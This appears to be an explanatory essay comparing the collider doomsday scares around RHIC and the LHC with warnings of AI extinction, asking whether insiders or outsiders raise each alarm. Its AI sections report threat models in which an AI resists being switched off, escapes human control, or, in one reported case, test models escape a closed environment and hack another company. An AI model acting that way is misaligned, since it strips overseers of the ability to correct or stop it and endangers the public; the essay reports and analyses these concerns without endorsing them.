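# Who raises the alarm: collider critics and AI researchers compared

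## What is the argument over who raises the alarm?

People have warned that particle colliders and artificial intelligence (AI) endanger all human life. Fear of colliders centered on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State switched on in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, switched on in 2008. Neither machine caused the disaster people feared. Fear of AI reached a mass audience in 2023 and again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post drew over 150 million views in two days, according to Forlini (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*.

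Some sceptics cite the collider episode as a reason to discount fears about AI. A common reply is that the two alarms came from different kinds of people. On this account, outsiders raised the alarm about colliders and physicists almost unanimously rejected it, whereas the warnings about AI come from winners of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computing), heads of AI laboratories and a large share of surveyed researchers. Sceptics have an answer to this reply.

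### What people feared

A collider accelerates particles and smashes them together so that physicists can study what comes out. The LHC does this at close to the speed of light in a 17-mile ring, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *The Ultimate Eco-Catastrophe* (2020). It mostly collides protons, and sometimes whole atomic nuclei. Carpineti (2026), in *Black Holes, Weird Particles, And False Vacuum Decay*, names three accidents that people feared. A collision might make a microscopic black hole that survived and swallowed the Earth. It might make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of strange quark matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it might tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread outward and destroy everything in its path. Physicists answered mainly by pointing to collisions that happen in nature. CERN's *Safety of the LHC* points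 out that cosmic rays routinely collide at higher energies than the LHC can reach, so whatever the machine does has already happened many times without harm. For RHIC, a committee of physicists argued that the Moon has survived constant bombardment by cosmic rays.

AI researchers who speak of catastrophe mean human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, not biased outputs or lost jobs, which nobody in the dispute denies. In the central scenario, developers build a system that is much more capable than humans and has different goals, and it causes extinction as it gathers resources or stops people from switching it off. *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* (Broad and Metz, 2026) describes other routes. AI might help malicious people make a virus, or companies might connect AI systems to power grids, markets and weapons and then lose control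 of them. AI might also hoard the world's economic resources, so that people slowly lose access to food and housing.

The danger from a collider is easier to calculate than the danger from AI. *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, a late 2023 essay from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, compares several cases of this kind. The physicists at Brookhaven had a well-developed theory to apply to their collider, RHIC, and evidence from the Moon, which has survived long exposure to cosmic rays. AI researchers have no agreed method for estimating the probability of extinction, and no one has yet observed a machine more capable than all humans. The lack of evidence comparable to the Moon's survival is a large part of why people argue about who is raising the alarm over AI.

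### Insiders, outsiders and testimony

Philosophers call a person's say-so *testimony* when someone else uses it as evidence for something they cannot check directly. A patient who accepts a diagnosis relies on testimony. So do most people who believe that the LHC is safe, since few of them have worked through the cosmic-ray calculation. Both alarm and reassurance usually reach the public as testimony.

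An *insider* is someone who works or has worked in the research field that builds the technology. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers, is an insider on AI. An *outsider* has no research standing in that field, though they may be respected in another. Martin Rees, who warned about colliders, counts as an outsider on them. When reporting his warnings, Gizmodo called him a respected astrophysicist and noted that he had no affiliation with CERN. Stephen Hawking, who warned about AI, was an outsider on AI.

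Insiders usually know the most about a technology, but they also have the most to gain or lose from it. A *disinterested expert* has the training to judge the danger and no stake in the project. When the physicist Adrian Kent criticised the RHIC safety studies in 2000, he asked for such experts to take part in the debate well before an experiment ran. The problem of interest applies to reassurances as well as alarms, because a particle physicist who calls a collider safe may be right but also wants it to run.

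The physicist Tony Rothman objected to this way of arguing. In *Apocalypse Not Now* (Project Syndicate, 2013), he recalled that a colleague, Grigory Vilkovisky, had claimed in 2008 that black holes radiate away only about half their mass, which would have made collider black holes last longer. The online debate that followed was mainly about Vilkovisky's credentials and Rothman's own, and hardly addressed whether Vilkovisky was right. Rothman wrote that only data, principles and mathematics count in science. That is sound advice for physicists, who can check the mathematics, but members of the public cannot follow it, and even specialists in AI have no agreed mathematics to check.

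### The three moves

The dispute runs in three moves:

1. **The precedent.** People once accused experts of risking the world with a collider. The experts went ahead and nothing happened, so the alarm about AI deserves the same dismissal.
2. **The reply.** The people who accused the physicists were outsiders, while many of those who warn about AI are insiders.
3. **The counter-reply.** Hype, selection or incentives explain why AI insiders are alarmed, so their alarm is poor evidence of danger.

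Published sceptics often argue from precedent, but mostly cite precedents other than colliders. James A. Lewis, in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, called AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, and listed the famine forecasts of the 1960s, overpopulation and peak oil. Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, wrote in *Scientific American* of the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". In April 2026, Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* traced a line from the interwar fear of bombing through nuclear winter and resource depletion to AI. In September 2026, Lind's *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* used the Covid pandemic as its precedent.

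Rothman, by contrast, wrote about the colliders but did not mention AI. His essay
 grouped the fears about RHIC and the LHC with the Y2K computer bug and the Mayan calendar, as predictions whose makers went quiet when the predictions failed. The nearest thing to a published comparison is a humour column from JALT, a language teachers' association in Japan, in which the writer hears of the AI "singularity" and thinks of the Swiss accelerator that was going to suck everyone into a black hole. No published sceptic in English seems to have rested the case against AI alarm on the LHC by name. The comparison appears mainly in informal debate, where people worried about AI also bring it up, as the model of a scare that laypeople spread and scientists corrected. The collider version of the precedent given above is therefore a reconstruction.

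Shermer's figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because living people can only list extinction forecasts that failed. They would arrive at zero percent whether the odds of survival had been good or terrible. Lewis's examples avoid this problem because a famine leaves survivors to record it, but they are better evidence about forecasts of famine than about forecasts of extinction. Palladium grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge apart from the general pattern. If a sceptic accepts this, a failed precedent counts against AI alarm only to the extent that the two cases are alike.

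In May 2023 a group of leading AI figures, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. About a week later Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who is sceptical of that risk, responded in a letter to his readers, *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023). He endorsed the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that a moral panic follows every new technology, as when people feared that elevators would cause brain fever and recorded sound would harm babies. Ng recalled that Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had warned of extinction about ten years earlier, when deep learning took off. He wrote that the new wave felt similar, except that it was more intense and had "buy-in from prominent scientists".

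The reply rests on that exception, and Ng, who argued the other side, both conceded it and acted on it. He wrote that he struggled to see how AI could cause extinction, but that he had to keep an open mind because he had high regard for some of the people who disagreed. He announced that he would talk to some people with a thoughtful view of the question.

### What the reply can claim

People who make the reply may be claiming either of two things, and they do not always notice which.

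The weak claim is that the collider case is a poor precedent for dismissing concern about AI. If the collider alarm failed because the people who raised it did not understand the physics, its failure is a poor guide to an alarm raised by people who do understand the machines. Someone who thinks AI is harmless can accept this claim, because it removes a reason for calm without giving a reason for fear.

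The strong claim is that insiders' concern is positive evidence of danger. Bernie Sanders made this claim on the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026, when he pointed to Hinton and his Nobel prize and said that one would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves are saying this (Ball, 2026, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*). Some people in online discussions make a more careful version of the argument. They note that practically no doctors worry that witches' curses threaten public health, while practically all climate scientists worry about carbon dioxide. AI researchers fall somewhere in between, and these people take the number of worried experts as a sign that the concern has some foundation. If the experts are wrong, they argue, it is a kind of mistake that experts can make. Others in the same discussions object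 that experts disagree about the danger, so anyone can pick the names that suit them.

The number of insiders who raise the alarm is not enough to support the strong claim, which holds only if insiders would be more likely to raise it if AI were dangerous than if it were safe. The ratio of those two probabilities is called the *likelihood ratio*. If it is one, the alarm is not evidence either way, however eminent the people who raise it.

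The reply that the alarm came from outsiders also fits the collider better than it fits some other items on the sceptics' lists. Palladium recounts that the great nuclear physicist Leo Szilard popularised the idea of the "cobalt bomb" in 1950, a weapon designed to spread fallout that would stay lethal for years. Many people came to expect that such fallout would end life on Earth. No one built the bomb, and Palladium judges the scenario unrealistic from the start, because weather spreads fallout too unevenly to cover the globe. Szilard was clearly an insider, so the reply would not work against a sceptic who cited his bomb as the precedent.

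### The counter-reply

Critics who make the counter-reply argue against the strong claim by offering explanations of insider alarm that would hold even if AI were safe. Most of these critics published in the weeks after Coxon's post.

Ball, a science writer, suggested that alarm can work as salesmanship, since a technology that could wipe out civilisation must be very powerful. He did not accuse Coxon of this, and he thought many people who make such claims believe them. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, pointed out that the warnings returned just as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. In Freethink's *Technology expert tells us why the AI “doomer” narrative is all wrong*, the technology commentator Kantrowitz argued that the fear benefits the largest companies, which can afford to comply with rules that would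 cripple smaller rivals.

Broad and Metz reported a different explanation, which is that many AI executives and researchers held their dire beliefs before the technology had shown much power, and believe in the risk partly because they always have. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company and was at Oxford when these ideas took hold there, told them that too many thinkers now interpret every event in light of a story more than a decade old. This is a *selection effect*: if people who already feared AI were unusually keen to work on it, surveys of the field will show fear whether or not the work gives grounds for it.

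The explanations are hard to reconcile. Benthall himself accepts that many founders of AI companies feared AI before they had anything to sell. If so, marketing cannot be the source of their fear, although it may help to explain why the fear gets so much attention now. A critic who makes the selection argument also can no longer claim that the fear is insincere.

Others doubt that building AI qualifies anyone to forecast extinction. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complained that the public assumes the makers of a technology know best. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, goes further. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes him as saying that forecasts of extinction by AI are "better understood as prophecies" because they all depend on untestable assumptions.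 Vermeer is closer to a disinterested expert than anyone at an AI company. Yet he and his colleagues examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as routes to extinction, and wrote that such threats "cannot be ruled out".

None of this refutes the weak claim. The collider fears are a comforting precedent because the physicists who examined them found no danger, and showing that AI insiders have bad reasons for alarm does not establish the same about AI. To restore the precedent, a sceptic would have to show that most competent judges reject the AI alarm too. Ng makes an argument of this kind in his letter, citing the computer scientist Chris Manning, who holds that a large, quiet majority of the AI community builds useful software and does not share the views of the loud minority. If Manning is right about the numbers, the AI case is closer to the collider case.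 The two still differ, because the majority he describes believes that the risks of AI can be mitigated, while CERN's reviewers found no danger to mitigate.

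## Who feared the colliders, and were they all outsiders?

Fear of colliders peaked in 1999, before RHIC started, and again in 2008, before the LHC did. The best-known people who went to court over it were Walter Wagner, Luis Sancho and Otto Rössler, none of whom was a particle physicist. But physicists also contributed to the fear. They worked out the theories that made the accidents conceivable, and a few of them criticised the official reassurances in print.

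### A letter to *Scientific American*

In 1999 *Scientific American* ran an article about RHIC called "A Little Big Bang". Wagner, a reader, wrote in about the possibility of the machine creating black holes. The magazine printed his letter in July with an answer by Frank Wilczek, a Princeton physicist who won a Nobel prize five years later. Wilczek wrote that black holes at RHIC were not credible, but he raised a danger that Wagner had not asked about. As the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) recounts in *The Black Hole Case*, Wilczek saw a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC might produce strangelets, though he thought a disaster from them "not plausible".

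Wilczek applied "respectable" to the making of strangelets and "not plausible" to the end of the world, but newspapers lost that distinction. On 18 July the *Sunday Times* of London ran the headline "Big Bang Machine Could Destroy Earth", which Mirsky, in *End of the World [1999 Edition]*, traces to Wilczek's reply, following an account by Robert Crease of Stony Brook University. So an insider brought strangelets to the public's attention while trying to calm a different fear.

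John Marburger, the director of Brookhaven, asked four physicists for a report: Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek himself. In September they reported that theory "firmly excluded" a strangelet disaster and that evidence from nature also ruled it out. On black holes, they calculated that the forces at RHIC were many orders of magnitude too weak, and they called a collider powerful enough to be even remotely dangerous "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Three theorists at CERN, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, concluded in a separate study that RHIC was safe. The press lost interest. Wagner sued in San Francisco and New York to keep RHIC from running at full energy, and lost both times.

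### The lawsuits of 2008

Wagner returned to court in March 2008, this time in Hawaii with Sancho, a Spanish science writer. They sued CERN and its American partners, including the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. They wanted a judge to halt the LHC for four months after CERN issued its newest safety report, and permanently unless someone could show that the machine was reasonably safe by industry standards. Lawyers for the US government replied that the suit came years too late and that the hazards were "overly speculative and not credible". In September the judge dismissed the case without ruling on the physics, because the court had no jurisdiction over the LHC, and the plaintiffs' appeal failed in August 2010. Wagner hurt his own cause by telling a television interviewer that the LHC had a 50% chance of destroying the Earth, since it would either happen or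 not.

Rössler was a more serious figure, a professor at the University of Tübingen who worked on theoretical biochemistry and chaos theory. Mathematicians know him for the Rössler attractor, the pattern that three simple equations trace out when they behave chaotically. He argued that black holes from the LHC might grow exponentially inside the Earth. In July 2008 he put his case to Rolf Landua, a physicist at CERN, who asked Hermann Nicolai to check it. Nicolai, a director of the Albert Einstein Institute, a German centre for gravity research, found that Rössler had misunderstood general relativity at an elementary level. He wrote that the paper "would not pass the referee process in a serious journal". Domenico Giulini, who commented alongside Nicolai, added that the argument contradicted itself and had no logical connection to the physics of the LHC.

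Rössler and a group of other Europeans sued CERN anyway, at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The court rejected the suit the day they filed it, 26 August 2008. Germany's constitutional court turned down a similar petition without a hearing in February 2010, on the grounds that the opponents had produced no plausible evidence for their theories.

By the definition used so far, Rössler was an outsider with a high reputation elsewhere. His case fits the common reply well, because his argument failed because of a mistake in a field he did not work in. Nicolai's review is also the kind of response Rothman wanted from physicists, since it addressed Rössler's reasoning and not his job title.

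### How complete was the rejection?

CERN had asked five physicists, the LHC Safety Assessment Group, to reassess the dangers. Four of them worked at CERN (John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano and Urs Wiedemann) and the fifth, Igor Tkachev, worked in Moscow. Their report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), came out that June and confirmed a 2003 CERN study group's finding that the collisions presented no danger. They expected any black hole to decay before it reached the walls of the detector. They also had data from RHIC, which had not been available in 1999, and it indicated that the LHC was very unlikely to produce strangelets.

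Other bodies then lined up behind them:

- Five outside scientists, including the Dutch theorist Gerard 't Hooft, reviewed the report for CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, and all 20 members of the committee approved their conclusions.
- The executive committee of the American Physical Society's Division of Particles and Fields stated that there was "nothing to fear" from particles made at the LHC.
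- Germany's Committee for Elementary Particle Physics published an open letter that dismissed Rössler's concerns.
- Britain's Institute of Physics published the review in one of its journals and endorsed it.

This list is impressive, but it doesn't show how many physicists thought the colliders were safe, and no one seems to have published a survey that asked them. The phrase "almost unanimous" is based on statements by official bodies and on how few people dissented. The statements are also less independent than they look, because the American and German committees both relied on the same review. Ellis, the first author of that review, never thought the question was open. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes him as telling *Physics World* in 2010 that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were a "foregone conclusion".

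The lack of dissent is better evidence. Johnson, who criticized how physicists had argued for safety, found that nobody in the particle-physics community proper had explicitly said the LHC might be unsafe. He described the most prominent critics as an astrophysicist, a chaos theorist and a mathematics professor. Nearly 9,000 physicists were officially involved in CERN's experiments. Some particle physicists may have kept doubts to themselves, and Johnson thought they had reasons to, but if even one in a thousand had been seriously alarmed, somebody would probably have heard from them.

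The comparison with AI is still uneven, because the evidence on AI includes surveys in which individual researchers privately gave a probability of disaster, while the evidence on colliders is what committees said in public. A committee either finds a danger or it doesn't, and it has no way to report that a few members would put the risk at one in a million. If someone had polled particle physicists in 2008, some might have given a risk above zero, but it is hard to believe that their answers would have come anywhere near the figures AI researchers give.

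### Where the frightening ideas came from

Brookhaven's committee had assumed that space has three dimensions when it called a dangerous collider a pipe dream. In 2001 two groups of physicists dropped that assumption. Savas Dimopoulos of Stanford and Greg Landsberg of Brown published "Black Holes at the Large Hadron Collider". Steven Giddings, of the University of California at Santa Barbara, and Scott Thomas wrote a paper about colliders as "black hole factories". If space has extra, hidden dimensions, gravity becomes strong at much lower energies than physicists had thought, and the LHC might produce a black hole every second.

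None of them meant this as a warning. They expected the black holes to evaporate at once, and many physicists hoped to see the debris. But it meant that one of the official assurances given in 1999 no longer held about two years later.

CERN's 2003 study group accepted that, if the new theory was right, the LHC would make black holes. Its case for safety relied on Stephen Hawking's 1974 argument that black holes give off radiation and so lose mass. Smaller holes are hotter and disappear faster. Most physicists accept Hawking's argument, but no one had observed the radiation, and a few theorists questioned it for reasons unrelated to colliders. Adam Helfer, a mathematician at the University of Missouri, wrote in 2003 that the prediction rested on "dubious assumptions". A year later William Unruh, who had done some of the main work supporting the prediction, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that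 whether real black holes emit the radiation was still an open question.

Wagner cited Unruh's paper as proof that CERN's assurances were unfounded. Unruh told the *New York Times* that the critics had missed his point, and that physics "would really, really have to be weird" for black holes not to evaporate. Still, CERN now needed a safety argument that would hold even if Hawking was wrong about evaporation. Giddings, who had predicted the black holes, wrote it with Mangano in 2008. They argued that any such black holes that were both stable and dangerous would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

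The other fears have a similar history. Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked in 1983 whether a collider could destabilise empty space, and showed that natural processes were much more likely to have done so first. Theoretical physicists were studying strangelets before Wilczek mentioned them in a magazine. Only the "bosenova" scenario, in which the LHC's liquid helium explodes and destroys part of Switzerland and France, seems to have come almost entirely from a layman. Johnson credits it to a science blogger, Alan Gillis. Two CERN theorists wrote a paper explaining why it could not happen.

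So the outsiders who raised the alarm were relying on physicists' ideas. This supports the common reply more than it weakens it, because the physicists who invented the black-hole theory, and understood it best, were not afraid of it. The history also shows that insiders could be wrong when they sounded most certain. Within nine years they gave three different reasons why colliders were safe: colliders could not make black holes, then the black holes would evaporate, then they would be harmless even if they did not. Johnson calls this a pattern of retreat, in which physicists quietly abandoned each argument once its weakness came out and offered the next with the same conviction. A kinder description is that they kept looking until they had an argument that did not depend on an unobserved effect. Both descriptions fit the facts, and a member of the public in 2008 had no easy way to choose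 between them.

### Rainer Plaga's black hole

The German astrophysicist Rainer Plaga made the most detailed case for danger in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008), which he posted online a month before the LHC started. Giddings and Mangano had considered two possibilities, that black holes evaporate immediately and that they never evaporate. Plaga described an intermediate case, a black hole that radiates very weakly while it is small and very strongly once it has grown.

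He took the idea from a model that Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms had published in 2002. In the standard theory for ordinary space, the power *P* that a black hole radiates falls with the square of its mass *M*, so that small holes burn out quickly:

*P* ∝ 1/*M*²

In the model of Casadio and Harms, holes below a certain threshold mass *M*ₙ behave the other way round, and the power rises with the mass:

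*P* ∝ *M*/*M*ₙ³

The two formulas give the same power when *M* equals *M*ₙ. A black hole created at the LHC would weigh about 10⁻²³ kilograms, so under the second formula it would hardly radiate and might last long enough to grow.

Plaga worked through an example with a threshold of 190,000 kilograms. Left alone, the hole would last about two seconds. Inside the Earth, it would grow to a kilogram in only a few thousandths of a second. By then it would radiate about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, roughly a third of the power the Earth receives from the Sun, and the radiation's pressure would keep it from growing further. It would go on turning matter into radiation for longer than the Sun will shine. Near the surface, it would release the energy of a large hydrogen bomb every second. Yet a similar hole inside a white dwarf, one of the dense stars in CERN's argument, would add too little light for astronomers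 to notice, so the survival of those stars would not show that such holes are harmless to the Earth.

His conclusion was much milder than the example. He wrote that there was a "definite residual risk" but did not ask CERN to cancel anything. He proposed that CERN raise the collision energy in small steps, analyse far more collisions than it planned to, and set up the detectors to catch a long-lived black hole so that operators could stop the machine. He also called Giddings and Mangano's work excellent and said he disagreed only with their starting assumptions.

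Giddings and Mangano (2008) answered before the end of the month in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*. They pointed out that the power a black hole radiates is proportional to 1/*R*², where *R* is its radius. For the black hole in Plaga's example, with a radius of about a ten-millionth of a metre, the standard formula gives a tenth of a microwatt. Plaga's figure was too high by a factor of 10²³. They traced the error to his use of the ordinary relation between mass and radius in a region where extra dimensions make it wrong. In ordinary space, a one-kilogram black hole would be about twenty orders of magnitude smaller than the one he described. By his own numbers, his black hole also radiated vastly more than the standard theory predicts, although it was supposed to radiate less.

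Plaga replied in a later version of his paper that they had criticised something he did not do. He had used Casadio and Harms's formula, and needed the ordinary one only to set its scale at the threshold mass. This answer is weaker than it sounds, because the scale determines how much power the hole gives off at every smaller mass, and he had set it in a range where, he acknowledged, nobody knows which formula applies. He complained with more reason that they had not answered his second argument. It was that their case from the dense stars covered only black holes above a certain minimum mass, and that physicists could not reliably predict how lighter ones would behave. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* also notes that they answered only some of his arguments.

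In January 2009 Casadio and Harms themselves, with Sergio Fabi, used their model to argue against catastrophic black hole growth. Plaga objected that their conclusion held only if the threshold mass was below about 10,000 kilograms, and that experiments had not yet excluded higher values. His paper never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

By the end of the exchange, the physicists who knew the subject best had rejected Plaga's conclusion, including the two whose theory he had used. But he was very different from Wagner. He could do the calculations, he published his assumptions, and 't Hooft, who was on the panel that endorsed CERN's review, had sent him critical comments on a draft. Although Plaga was strictly an outsider to particle physics, particle physicists had to answer his argument with calculations.

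### Critics of the reassurance

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, asked in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) whether the official studies supported their conclusions. He did not argue that RHIC was dangerous.

Dar and his colleagues at CERN had calculated an upper limit on the chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth during its planned ten years. The limit was 2 in 100 million. Kent multiplied it by the number of people then alive:

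2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120

So the study showed only that the expected number of deaths was at most 120. Under the Brookhaven committee's most cautious limit, about 1 in 100,000, the expected number could be as high as 60,000.

Kent was careful to say that he was not predicting 120 deaths, though people have sometimes quoted the figure that way. It is based on an upper limit on the risk, and he wrote that the true risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct. He argued that anyone who offers the limit alone as a reason to go ahead must be willing to go ahead even if the risk is that high, and he thought it clear that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit on the risk by the world's population. But this is a normal step in risk analysis, which generally treats a small chance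 of an enormous loss as at least as bad as a certain loss equal to the average.

Kent also found plain mistakes. Dar's group had said that their limit, a 2 in 100 million chance of disaster per ten years of running, made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But that is 50 million ten-year periods, so at the limit one should expect to destroy the Earth once in that time. The Brookhaven physicists had made a similar mistake in the first version of their report, where they described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

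Kent later guessed that this had happened because the committee relied on the Moon argument. It is true that if disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, which would almost certainly have destroyed it. But if the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets would be only one, and the Moon would have about a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's survival is therefore strong evidence against a near-certain disaster but weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 chance of one.

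The Brookhaven group withdrew its comments about the limits after Kent objected, and said in the revised version that it would not try to decide what level of risk was acceptable. It still held that the theoretical arguments were enough without them. Kent accepted that this case might be defensible, but complained that the public had heard a different one. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still sent readers to the original version.

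Kent's proposed replacement is more open to dispute. Based on British rules for nuclear waste, he reckoned that an acceptable limit would have to be far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and lower still if future generations count. Officials at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a looser standard, the "asteroid test", which would allow an artificial risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Dar's main limit, which works out at two in a billion a year, would narrowly have failed even that test. Kent admitted that many thoughtful people found the test reasonable, but he disagreed because an unavoidable danger does not usually excuse adding an avoidable one.

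Francesco Calogero, a theoretical physicist at the University of Rome, had made a related complaint in 2000. He had once led Pugwash, the scientists' disarmament organisation, and accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on its behalf. He thought that the RHIC studies leaned towards reassuring the public, and that most of the colleagues he had talked to worried more about public relations than about objectivity. He did not claim that RHIC would make strangelets. He also agreed with the official view that a simple calculation ruled out black holes, and so shared the assumption that space has only three dimensions, which others gave up a year later.

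Newspapers often cited Martin Rees as an eminent scientist who feared colliders. In a 2003 book, he put an upper limit of 1 in 50 million on the chance that RHIC would cause a catastrophe. This figure made him sound alarming, but CERN's theorists had published the same one, 2 in 100 million, to reassure people. Rees said in 2008 that he was not losing sleep over the LHC, that people had misquoted his book, and that they should read the latest safety study. He was also less of an outsider than his lack of ties to CERN suggests, since he had helped write the 1983 paper on the stability of empty space.

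Kent and Calogero are harder to classify as insiders or outsiders. Neither was the kind of particle physicist who builds colliders, but both had the training to judge the arguments, so they come close to being disinterested experts. Kent did have a tie to CERN, which supported him financially while he wrote the paper, but that gave him a reason not to criticize colliders.

### Did any qualified physicist predict a catastrophe?

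Saying that a collider will destroy the Earth is different from saying that physicists have not shown it to be safe. The second claim is about the physicists' arguments, so it can be true even if the collider is harmless. Kent made this kind of claim about RHIC, and he was right. The Brookhaven committee conceded his main point, and the collider then ran without incident. Its safe operation counts against Wagner's fears, but it has no bearing on whether 1 in 10,000 was a comfortable margin.

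No physicist with research standing in a relevant field seems to have made the first kind of claim. Plaga came closest, describing a disaster that would follow if one particular theory were true and its unknown quantities had unlucky values. Kent thought the risk was probably zero, and Unruh rejected critics' use of his work. Richard Posner, an American judge, concluded in a 2004 book that RHIC was probably not worth the risk, but he was weighing a remote danger against modest benefits, not forecasting a disaster. Even Rössler argued only that a catastrophe was plausible. Of the people discussed here, only Wagner gave high odds, which he got by counting the possible outcomes.

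The common reply is therefore right that outsiders raised the alarm and that the field that built the machines rejected it. But it is wrong to say that all the critics were outsiders and that experts had no complaint, because a Cambridge theorist found errors of basic probability in two official studies.

An AI researcher who says only that no one has shown advanced AI to be safe is in much the same position as Kent, and the colliders had critics like that too. The reply therefore needs AI researchers who go further and say that catastrophe is likely, or at least that it has a substantial probability. No qualified person said this about the colliders.

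## Which AI researchers warn of catastrophe, and which disagree?

Several leading AI researchers have said there is a substantial probability that the technology they work on will kill everyone, which no qualified physicist said about the colliders. Fewer researchers have gone this far than the long lists of signatures suggest, because most of the well-known joint warnings are weaker than what some signatories have said individually. Other researchers, including a Turing Award winner, think the danger is remote.

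### What the joint warnings claim

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook. According to AI Impacts, the signatories based their request on scientific uncertainty about where AI development would lead. This resembles Adrian Kent's complaint that nobody had properly shown RHIC to be safe. Russell makes a more definite argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, that a very capable machine with a badly chosen goal would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it could not reach the goal once it was off.

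Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published the one-sentence statement that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". They included Russell, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading laboratories (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic). The sentence contains no probability, date or mechanism, so someone who put the risk at one in a thousand could have signed it in good conscience. The laboratory heads' signatures are still remarkable, because nobody who ran CERN or Brookhaven ranked a collider with nuclear war.

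On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that test models had escaped a closed environment and hacked another company, employees of the AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By launch, 1,134 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed it (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). A copy of that day's list has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The programmer Simon Willison later gave a total of 1,324. The signatories include Amodei, his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

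The signatories saw "a real risk" that AI would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Fortune (2026) reported that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. 6abc's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, overstated this request. People who disagree about whether a slowdown will be necessary could sign the letter.

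*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 28 September 2026) is the most detailed joint warning. The 22 co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Those who work for companies signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Not all are AI researchers; Hilary Greaves is a philosopher and Anton Korinek an economist.

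They use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI systems take over the work of AI research and build better successors, compressing years of progress into months or less. Only thousands of people do the most advanced AI research today. Because companies can copy AI systems and run them side by side, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers. As evidence that automation has begun, Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own report that in August 2026 its systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

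They fear that society may not adapt in time, that humans may permanently lose control of the systems, and that one company or country may turn a small lead into a decisive one. *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* (Jeong, 2026) quotes the paper's warning that, at the extreme, losing control could mean human extinction. But they also say an intelligence explosion is far from certain, as Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. A shortage of computing power, long training runs, tasks that resist automation, or diminishing returns could prevent one.

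So the warning from Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors depends on two uncertain steps, that automation sets off an intelligence explosion and that people then lose control. The 2001 papers on black holes at the LHC also depended on an unproven assumption, but the physicists expected no harm, whereas the AI researchers are asking governments to prepare emergency plans.

### The insiders who give odds

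People in AI call a personal estimate of the chance of disaster a *p(doom)*. Two Axios articles, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* and *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected several of these estimates, and AI Impacts had collected others in 2023. The people who gave them did not all have the same disaster in mind.

| Who | Odds | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Turing Award winner | 10–20% | Human extinction |
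| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | Over 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |
| Paul Christiano, former OpenAI researcher | 10–20% | Human extinction |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" |
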